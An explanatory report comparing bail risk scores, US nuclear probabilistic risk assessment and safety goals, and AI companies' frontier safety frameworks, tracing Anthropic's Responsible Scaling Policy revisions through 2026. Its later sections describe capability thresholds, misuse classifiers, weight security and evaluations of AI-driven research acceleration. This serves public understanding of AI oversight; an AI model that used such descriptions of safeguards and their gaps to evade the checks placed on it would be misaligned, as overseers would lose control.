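A 2018 California law would have replaced cash bail with risk scores, releasing low-risk defendants and keeping many high-risk ones in jail. Bail-bond companies, which the law would have put out of business, collected enough signatures to suspend it and force a referendum, Proposition 25. In November 2020, about 56 percent of voters rejected the law.

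The bail companies and the state Republican Party campaigned against it, but so did the California NAACP, Human Rights Watch and the ACLU of Southern California. The companies wanted to keep cash bail, while the civil rights groups wanted to end it but feared that the new system would build in racial bias and give judges more power to detain people. The vote kept cash bail, but it is hard to tell from the result what voters thought of the risk scores, because they could not choose to abolish cash bail without them.

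The referendum did not stop California counties from using existing risk scores as advice. A 2019 law requires counties that use the scores to validate them and publish information about how they work.

### Scores in 2026

The scandal led few jurisdictions to stop using risk scores. Wisconsin kept COMPAS and added a warning. According to Imai and colleagues, dozens of jurisdictions nationwide now give judges the PSA. In an appendix dated August 2023, Stevenson and Doleac list states that use some form of risk assessment in sentencing, including Alabama, Colorado, Illinois and Oregon. The Center for Justice Innovation's *Less Jail, More Safety?* (2026) concludes that a package of reforms that included a risk tool strengthened public safety and reduced the use of jail in New Orleans and Lucas County, Ohio.

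Scandal seems to have had more effect on how much authority a score could gain. The California law, which would have given scores legal weight, failed. Illinois abolished cash bail in 2023 without basing its new system on a score, and its law forbids judges to detain anyone based on a score alone. Professional status helps explain why advisory scores lasted, since judges had little reason to fight a number they could ignore, and judges' independence also helps explain why the scores had so little effect.

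New Jersey still uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), and its courts told legislators in spring 2026 that the tool was working as designed. But under amendments the legislature passed in 2022 and 2023, pretrial staff must recommend against release for some defendants facing certain gun or car-theft charges, whatever their score. This rule is also mechanical, but cruder than the PSA, and the New Jersey Judiciary says it knows of no way to measure whether each amendment has worked. A judge still makes the final decision, and can order detention only if the prosecutor asks for it. When legislators asked how many people the gun rules had kept in jail, the courts could offer only a rough count. Of 146 gun charges that made a defendant eligible for detention in the year to June 2025, about half were against people whom judges had detained.

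## Numerical safety goals for nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American power reactors, has too few accidents to check its estimates of meltdown risk against. Only one large American power reactor has melted down, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, whereas a court can check a bail score against the records of thousands of defendants within a year or two. Engineers therefore calculate the risk of a meltdown from the failure rates of a reactor's parts. The NRC has used such calculations more and more since the 1980s, but it has repeatedly declined to make its numerical safety goals binding limits.

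### Estimating accidents that have not happened

The method, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), starts with something that could go wrong and follows what might happen next. Suppose that a small pipe carrying cooling water breaks once in every 100 years of a reactor's operation. The main emergency pump fails to start 1 time in 100, and the backup pump fails 1 time in 20. If both fail, the core overheats and melts. The containment, the thick building around the reactor, then lets out a large amount of radioactive material 1 time in 10. An event tree gives each of these possibilities a branch (all the numbers here are invented):

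| What happens after the break | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Main pump works | 0.01 × 0.99 | 1 in 101 |
| Main pump fails, backup works | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.95 | 1 in 10,500 |
| Both fail, containment holds | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.9 | 1 in 222,000 |
| Both fail, containment fails | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 1 in 2,000,000 |

The last two rows add up to a core damage frequency of 1 in 200,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). In a real assessment, analysts add up the frequencies of thousands of such sequences. They take the failure rates of pumps and valves mostly from maintenance records, but they have to rely much more on judgment for human error.

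Multiplying the two pumps' failure rates assumes that they fail independently. If 1 in 10 of the main pump's failures has a cause that also disables the backup, such as a flood, the core damage frequency nearly triples, to about 1 in 69,000. An analyst who overlooks the flood will underestimate this frequency and won't find the mistake by checking the arithmetic.

### How safe is safe enough?

In 1954 Congress told the nuclear regulator to ensure "adequate protection" of the public but did not define the term. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by Hossein Nourbakhsh, engineers responded by imagining severe accidents, making pessimistic assumptions about them, and requiring several layers of protection. They did not estimate how much risk remained.

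In a 1969 article, *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, the engineer Chauncey Starr asked how much risk should remain. Starr studied the risks people already lived with and concluded that they accepted roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, than from ones imposed on them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), which calls for society to set risk thresholds for AI too, quotes Starr's proposal for nuclear power. The proposal set an upper bound of about 1 death a year per 10,000 people, similar to the risks of routine living, and a design target of about a hundredth of the smallest risk from natural hazards.

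However, people can put up with a risk without agreeing to it. In 1978, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly about existing risks, and the respondents judged many of them too high. Starr also thought that experts in a democracy should only measure the risk and leave others to choose the threshold.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its summary

In October 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first full probabilistic risk assessment of American reactors, the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). A team under Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineer, studied two plants in detail and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, but that most meltdowns would kill few people or none in the short term.

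Most readers saw only the executive summary, which compared an average American's yearly risk of death from various causes:

| Cause | Chance of death in a year |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
| Air travel | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Accidents at 100 reactors | 1 in 5,000,000,000 |

It also estimated that a reactor accident was about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people. These comparisons left out people who would die of cancer years after an accident. They also gave single figures for reactors, as if the estimates were as reliable as the statistics on car crashes.

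The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the government's use of the study as proof that reactors were safe. Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for the NRC, also wrote to the agency with misgivings about the study, particularly its summary. The NRC responded by setting up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis.

Lewis's group reported in September 1978. The group supported the method and wanted the NRC to use it more, but could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. It thought Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. It also found that the summary described the study poorly.

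On 18 January 1979 the NRC (1979) issued a statement accepting these criticisms. It withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary, called the peer review inadequate, and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast the following week, called this a psychological boost for opponents of nuclear power. However, the agency told a correspondent that it still supported the study itself, WASH-1400.

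The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, whose first president was Starr, agreed with Lewis on most points but defended the numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the numbers were probably quite pessimistic and, if too optimistic, were off by a factor of less than four.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and little radiation escaped.

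The accident cast doubt on Rasmussen's estimate. American power reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years by then, so at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year there had been only about a 2 percent chance of a meltdown. But the NRC's rules had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, whereas WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. Lewis's group had complained that the NRC was ignoring this finding. After the accident, PRA looked like a better guide to where trouble would start than the judgment behind the existing rules.

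The scandal therefore discredited expert judgment more than the formula. Within seven weeks the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent expert panel that advises the NRC, called for numerical safety goals. The committee admitted that engineering judgment would often be the main or only basis for a decision, but thought numbers could serve as a yardstick for that judgment. Two official inquiries told the NRC to explain its safety objectives better. According to the NRC's *Task V.A*, the agency's action plan called for numerical goals as far as practical.

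### The goals of 1986

The advisory committee published a trial scheme in 1980. For each kind of risk, it set a limit that no plant should exceed and a lower goal. A plant would also have to make any further improvement that cost less than $1 million for each cancer death it prevented, or $5 million for each early death. The committee gave extra weight to accidents that killed many people at once.

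The NRC adopted something much simpler. It tried out a draft for two years from 1983, during which its staff compared past decisions with the goals. The decisions were generally consistent with the goals, but this depended on how the staff applied them and treated the uncertainties. The final policy came out in August 1986, four months after the Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine. It has two numerical health objectives:

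- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Americans had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first objective is about 1 in 2 million. The second is about 1 in 500,000.

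To test a plant against these objectives, an analyst has to estimate whether the core will melt, how much radiation will escape, where the wind will carry it and how quickly people will leave. The NRC therefore mostly uses a simpler figure, the core damage frequency. In 1990 it called a frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year "a very useful subsidiary benchmark", although it had left that number out of the 1986 policy.

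The 1986 policy proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define the term. The staff spent years trying to define it and gave up in 1993, after concluding that any definition would make the guideline far stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent.

### Why the numbers stayed goals

When the NRC looked at a sample of PRAs in 1990, the plants appeared to do better than the health objectives required, so a binding limit would probably have cost the industry little at the time. The agency still refused to make the objectives licensing requirements because the uncertainties were too large. It used them to judge whether its regulations as a whole were strict enough, and continued to judge each plant by whether it complied with those regulations. A later decision described the safety goals as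 "goals" and not limits.

The NRC also had a procedural reason not to make the goals binding. Opponents of a reactor could challenge its licence at a public hearing, where the 1983 policy barred anyone from litigating the goals. If the goals had been binding, opponents could have attacked every assumption behind a plant's risk estimate, much as railways and power companies had once attacked the Army Corps of Engineers' cost-benefit figures. The demand for legibility after Three Mile Island helped produce the goals, but the prospect of such challenges probably helped keep them advisory.

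Professional status explains less here, since the reactor experts on the advisory committee asked for the goals. But they wanted to keep their discretion, and in 1986 they worried that cost-benefit calculations would become the main factor in safety decisions. Environmental groups had a similar worry. The NRC revised a separate policy on severe accidents partly because public commenters complained of too much reliance on probabilistic risk assessment. Liability also seems a weak explanation, because federal law caps what a plant's owner can owe after an accident.

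### Numbers beside engineering rules

Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC issued in 1998, gave the numbers a more definite role. It covers plant owners who want to change the terms of their licence, for example to test a pump less often. The owner calculates how much the change would add to the yearly core damage frequency:

- The NRC will normally consider an increase of less than 1 in a million.
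- It will consider an increase of between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 if the plant's total stays below 1 in 10,000.
- It will not normally consider a larger increase.

The limits for large, early releases of radiation are ten times lower. Even if the change meets the numerical limits, it must also comply with existing regulations, preserve several independent layers of protection, keep adequate safety margins, and include monitoring afterwards.

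The guide gave the industry a reason to like PRA, because a plant could now use it to get out of a costly requirement that did little for safety, much as lenders had used scorecards to skip the credit bureau report.

But the NRC could also disregard its numerical guidelines. In late 2001 its staff prepared to order the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year and inspect its reactor lid for cracks. The owner asked for more time, and the NRC, relying partly on a risk estimate, let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the cooling water. In 2004 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, concluded that the NRC's risk estimate was flawed and too low, but still exceeded the level of risk the agency generally accepted.

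### British and aviation limits

Britain's Health and Safety Executive published limits for nuclear risk in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988), after a long public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell. The agency considered an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 intolerable for any member of the public, and suggested 1 in 100,000 as the benchmark for a new nuclear station. It regarded an annual risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

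The British upper limit looks much laxer than the American goals, but the law requires operators who meet it to keep reducing risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The numbers for accidents are guidance and, unlike this duty, are not binding. The American advisory committee had proposed a similar scheme in 1980, with an upper limit, a goal and a cost test.

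Aviation comes closer to making a number a condition of approval. The maker of an airliner must show that any system failure likely to destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived this figure from past accident rates. Serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from system failures, or one in ten million flight hours. Dividing that rate among an assumed hundred possible catastrophic failures on each aircraft gives one in a billion for each. Regulators also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

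Airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year, enough for regulators to check the overall accident rate, but not enough to check directly whether a single system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. That figure depends on assumptions about how people respond as well as how parts fail. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly correct a malfunction of the 737 MAX's flight-control software, but such malfunctions contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

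### Checking a rate of 1 in 10,000

The same problem is much worse for reactors. If accidents happen independently at a rate r per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in T reactor-years is

e^(−rT)

To support a claim that r is below 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence, the accident-free record must be so long that a rate of 1 in 10,000 would have produced it only 5 percent of the time:

e^(−T/10,000) = 0.05, so T = 10,000 × ln 20 ≈ 30,000 reactor-years

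America's 94 or so reactors would have to run for about 320 years, or 30,000 reactor-years, without a core damage accident to show with 95% confidence that they meet the goal of fewer than 1 in 10,000 reactor-years. A single accident would raise the requirement to about 47,000 reactor-years. Checking the large-release guideline of 1 in a million would take about 3 million reactor-years without a large release. Owners also keep modifying their plants, so the early part of such a long record would describe reactors that have since changed.

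The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Large reactors have melted down in three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in Japan, where three cores melted in 2011. That is one accident per 6,700 reactor-years. The table shows how likely three or more accidents would have been under different true rates:

| True rate per reactor-year | Expected accidents | Chance of three or more |
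|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 20,000 (WASH-1400) | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1% |

The record is therefore compatible with the NRC's benchmark and slightly at odds with WASH-1400, though Rasmussen's team studied American reactors, not Soviet ones. It is very hard to reconcile with an average risk as low as 1 in 100,000. The physicist Suvrat Raju goes further in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016), arguing that the record rules out the industry's risk estimates with high confidence.

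Defenders answer that Chernobyl's design would never have won a licence in the West, and that owners have since fixed the weaknesses that Three Mile Island and Fukushima exposed. Both points are reasonable, but the sociologist John Downer argues in *Disowning Fukushima* (2014) that experts can explain away any accident in this way. They can say that the plant was different or that someone did the assessment badly, so no accident ever counts against the method. At Fukushima the defences assumed a tsunami of about 6 metres, and a wave more than twice that height flooded most of the backup generators at once. An event tree leaves out a shared cause of failure like this if nobody has thought of it.

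Engineers can test the individual parts of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), since they have plenty of data on how often pumps fail to start. They can also study near misses, and the NRC has long calculated how close these came to damaging a core. A PRA can show that one weakness matters much more than another even if its estimate of total risk is wrong, and its defenders value this use most. In 1987 the advisory committee listed many limits of the method, including gaps in the data and analysis, but still concluded that the NRC and the industry would make more consistent decisions with it than without it.

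Meehl reviewed studies that compared the accuracy of expert and statistical predictions, but nuclear accidents are too rare for such a comparison. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted probabilistic risk assessment without evidence that the method's overall estimates were accurate, and this lack of evidence became a main argument against binding limits.

### Licensing reform up to 2026

That argument came up again when the NRC wrote Part 53, a new set of licensing rules meant for many kinds of reactor. Its staff proposed adding the two health objectives to the standards a plant would have to meet, which would have made them binding for the first time. The commissioners rejected this in March 2024. One commissioner cited the long-standing policy that the goals apply to reactors in general and not to individual plants.

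The Breakthrough Institute, an advocacy group that supports nuclear power, welcomed the decision in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Charts a Path Forward on Part 53*. It argued that no owner could show compliance because the health effects were too small to measure at a working plant. Utility Dive reported that "comprehensive plant risk metrics" would replace the objectives, and developers will propose these metrics themselves. Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026 as an optional alternative to the older rules, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

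In May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. The largest part of the agency's response is a proposal of about 550 pages, dated 1 July 2026. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports officials' estimate that the proposal could save the agency and the industry up to $1.86 billion.

A reactor owner may make an alteration without asking the NRC first if the owner can show that it causes no "more than minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of an accident. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains that, under the proposed changes, owners could show this using core damage frequency alongside safety margins and layers of protection. The NRC says the figures would supplement the engineering basis of the licence, not replace it. Owners could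 also propose risk-based alternatives to many fixed limits on temperature, pressure or dose.

All of this would be voluntary. "The name of the game right now is optionality," the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters. An owner could use probabilistic risk assessment where it allows more than the old rule and keep to the old rule elsewhere. That makes the method attractive to owners, but it also means the results would hardly constrain them.

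On the same day, the NRC proposed that its radiation rules no longer require doses to be kept "as low as is reasonably achievable". It said the current standards allow "excessive subjectivity" and lead to overly cautious assessments.

The replacement would rely on explicit dose limits and reporting thresholds. Here the NRC is willing to let a binding mechanical rule replace judgment. An inspector can also measure dose with a badge, which is not possible for the risk of a meltdown.

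Nieh expected the commissioners to consider the final licensing rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Smaller changes have moved faster. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), a rule completed in October lets applicants rely on test data from demonstration reactors run under the Departments of Energy and War, though they must identify any differences that could affect safety. For a new design, such data can replace some assumptions in a risk estimate, but a few years of testing cannot show how often a rare accident will happen.

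In November the NRC also narrowed the work of the advisory committee that had drafted the first safety goals. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will focus on significant safety issues and on "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies, so the agency can meet the executive order's licensing deadlines.

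## AI companies' safety thresholds

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly don't try to calculate how likely a disaster such as an AI-assisted biological attack is, because they have too little data. Reactor engineers can start from how often pumps and valves fail, but AI companies have no comparable records. Instead, they test what each model can do. Their published policies on severe risks, known as frontier safety frameworks, set out which abilities require which safeguards.

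Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, and eleven other companies had published their own by early 2026. For more than two years, Anthropic implied that it would stop developing models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that commitment in February 2026 but voluntarily delayed its next model that November.

### Capability as a stand-in for risk

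Anthropic (2026) describes its original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a given level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the company had to have specified safeguards in place. One threshold concerns models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Its safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous material in users' requests and the model's answers. They also include security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifiers.

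To estimate the risk itself, a company would have to know how many people want to build such a weapon, how many would turn to an AI model, how often they would get past the classifiers and how often the attack would succeed. Nobody has good figures for any of this. A company can, however, test a model's abilities before releasing it, and people who disagree about the odds of an attack can still agree that a model with certain abilities needs protection. But like early nuclear safety rules, a capability threshold doesn't measure how much risk remains once the safeguards are working.

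An if-then commitment has the form of a mechanical decision rule, but someone still has to judge whether a model's help is "significant". The company's own staff make that judgment, and the company bears the burden if they decide it is.

### Marginal risk

A company can also ask how much risk its model adds beyond what would exist without it. This marginal risk depends on what other companies have already released.

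Suppose five companies offer equally capable models with weak safeguards. The chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 in 500 a year while any of these models is available and 1 in 5,000 if none is (the figures are invented). If one company withdraws its model, attackers can use the other four, and the chance stays at 1 in 500. Each company can therefore truthfully claim that its marginal risk is zero, even though the five models together make an attack ten times as likely.

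A limit on marginal risk therefore mainly constrains the first company to reach a new level of ability, because later companies can argue that the leader's model already poses the same risk. The argument for using marginal risk anyway is that a company that holds back alone loses business without making anyone safer. Both points are correct, which is why a company acting alone finds it so hard to keep a strict limit.

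### The policy before 2026

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Its early models needed ASL-2, and more dangerous ones would need ASL-3. The company left the higher levels largely undefined because it didn't yet know what safeguards models at those levels would require. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) repeated the central commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

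The commitment always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the early versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version had a much broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. This clause was in a footnote, and many readers took the commitment to be binding.

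Anthropic also found it hard to follow its own procedures exactly. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several lapses (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they might have understated its abilities. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, extended the testing interval from three months to six, and concluded that its policy needed to be more flexible.

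The policy's clearest success came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. The company says it developed more accurate classifiers against chemical and biological weapons because it had to meet this standard. Outsiders cannot check what it would have built without the policy, but this is the best evidence that a capability threshold changed a company's behavior. But in the same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that its safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing model weights. The policy had previously excluded only sophisticated insiders working for a state.

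The next threshold concerned AI that does AI research. A model would cross it if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and the company would then have to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. By February 2026 its model Claude Opus 4.6 was doing so well on most of the relevant tests that they could no longer establish whether it had crossed the threshold. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that such assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

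Burgess's parole table had a similar weakness, since some of its points depended on a psychiatrist's opinion, such as whether a prisoner was egocentric. But the 16 employees had a conflict of interest that the psychiatrist did not, because they were helping to decide whether their employer would face a demanding new requirement.

### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic announced its decision about Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, which removed the threshold in question.

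| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Implied pause in training and release | No commitment to pause |
| ASL-3 safeguards, already in use | Required | Kept, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Required at a later level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | Written safety case once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Work towards published goals once a model can double the pace of AI progress |
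| Reporting | Mostly about individual models | Risk Report on all relevant models every three to six months |

Anthropic publishes its goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of projects with target dates. It grades its own progress on the goals and says they are not hard commitments. The company also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards, if it can do so at a similar cost.

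Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed its default. It used to plan for strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors didn't adopt them. It now plans for weaker ones, which it will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic estimates the overall and marginal risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it decided to go ahead. If the decision rests partly on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must approve the report. Outside review was limited at first. Version 3.0 of the policy required it only if the model was "highly capable" and Anthropic judged that it had significantly redacted the public report. No model had reached that level when the policy came out.

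The new version also removed all mention of cyber operations, which the old one had listed as an ability to assess. Anthropic gave no explanation. Later that year its main competitor, OpenAI, gave two models its highest risk rating for cyber abilities.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's first reason was that its thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high either, since knowing biology is different from being able to make a weapon. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty about the risk was a weak argument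 for asking governments and competitors to act.

The second reason was competition. The latest version of Anthropic's policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), argues that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

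American transplant surgeons avoided a similar problem because their formula applied to every hospital and the government could enforce it. No such authority existed over AI companies. Anthropic responded by separating what it would do alone from what it thought everyone should do, and campaigning for the second.

Finally, some of the planned safeguards were more than any single company could achieve alone. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, has defined a security level that would stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model, but says this level is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

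These reasons differ in strength. The limits of security are well documented, and a company can't sensibly promise security that nobody can achieve. But a company can always pause, so only the argument from competition justifies dropping a commitment to do so. That argument depends on a prediction about what competitors and governments would do if Anthropic stopped.

### A broken promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, defended the new version in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

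Karnofsky opposes rigid commitments partly because of the incentives they create. If declaring a threshold crossed means a company must pay for very costly safeguards or even stop work, it has a strong reason not to declare it. Its public statements may then understate the risk. Karnofsky also stresses how much effort ASL-3 took and doubts that sufficient regulation is coming soon. He prefers ambitious goals that a company reports on openly.

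The incentive problem affects any rule that a company applies to itself. One solution is to soften the consequences of crossing a threshold. Another is to keep the consequences but let someone outside the company decide whether it has crossed the threshold, which would remove the conflict of interest. Anthropic argued that no established organisations existed to do this kind of outside review.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, was much more critical. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he counts the commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous among those abandoned. He also notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when the company made these commitments. In a follow-up post, he writes that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A company's freedom to revise its policy is a weak answer to this charge, because the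 company can keep to the letter of the policy and still mislead people who trusted it.

Williams and Freund were also negative at first but later became more favourable. They agree that Anthropic let people believe the commitment was binding and failed to correct them, and they think dropping it makes the release of a dangerously risky model more likely. They also think a pause would have been a dramatic warning to governments, and that a Risk Report in which the company admits to high risk but defends a release would not have the same effect. But they had never expected Anthropic to pause. If the company had kept the commitment and then used its escape clause, it would have had a strong incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't, so they concluded that it was better to be honest about the constraints.

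They were less satisfied with what replaced the commitment, because Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or a board vote before releasing any model above a certain level of ability. Neither would have been much of a burden. They also worried that companies which had copied Anthropic's policy would now drop the commitment too, without adding the reports.

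### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other companies had included similar escape clauses in their policies before Anthropic rewrote its own. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement abilities. A model rated "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model rated "Critical" could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches one.

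| | Anthropic, version 3 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company, with approval from the board and the Trust if marginal risk is part of the case | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |
| Numbers | AI progress at twice its earlier pace | Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A tenfold cut in the cost of major cyberattacks |
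| Grounds for departing | Stronger safeguards depend largely on what competitors do | A competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Adoption may depend on whether other companies adopt similar measures |

In all three, the company decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI can use its exception only if it announces that it is doing so, finds that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and still protects its model better than the competitor does. Parole examiners similarly had to give written reasons for departing from their guidelines, but they also needed a colleague's agreement, and prisoners could take the board to court.

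None of the numbers is a probability. OpenAI's definition of severe harm sets how bad an outcome must be for the framework to cover it, but not how likely the company may allow it to be. The nuclear safety goals do limit likelihood, although nobody could check directly whether the limit was met.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52 percent. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate or specified a capability level at which they would stop development. The scores reflect what the companies wrote, and a company with a vague framework may still be careful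 in practice. The study predates version 3.0, so clear stopping points were already rare when Anthropic withdrew its implied commitment to pause.

### A threshold with a number in it

Anthropic revised its policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 stated that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

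Anthropic now defines its threshold for AI research fairly precisely. A model meets the threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier pace and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's own example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently. The combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81 times, so the pace has doubled when a single year brings an 81-fold gain, not an 18-fold one. In general,

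acceleration = ln(gain in one year) / ln(normal gain in one year)

Anthropic compares progress with the normal gain, the gain it would expect if AI had contributed little to the research. Nobody can observe the normal gain, so Anthropic has to estimate it, and a small change in the estimate can determine whether the threshold is crossed. If the normal gain is 9, a 76-fold gain is an acceleration of 1.97, just below the threshold, but if the normal gain is 8.5, the acceleration is 2.02, just above it.

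According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR saw the private version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by then. Most of the researchers at METR and Anthropic who were involved leaned towards thinking it had not.

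Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in an amendment to its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. It said this was "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen in current models. The day before, it had published an assessment of its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which said the model did not appear to meet the threshold. The first version of the prospectus, on 26 October, had warned investors that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November the company added that this had already happened.

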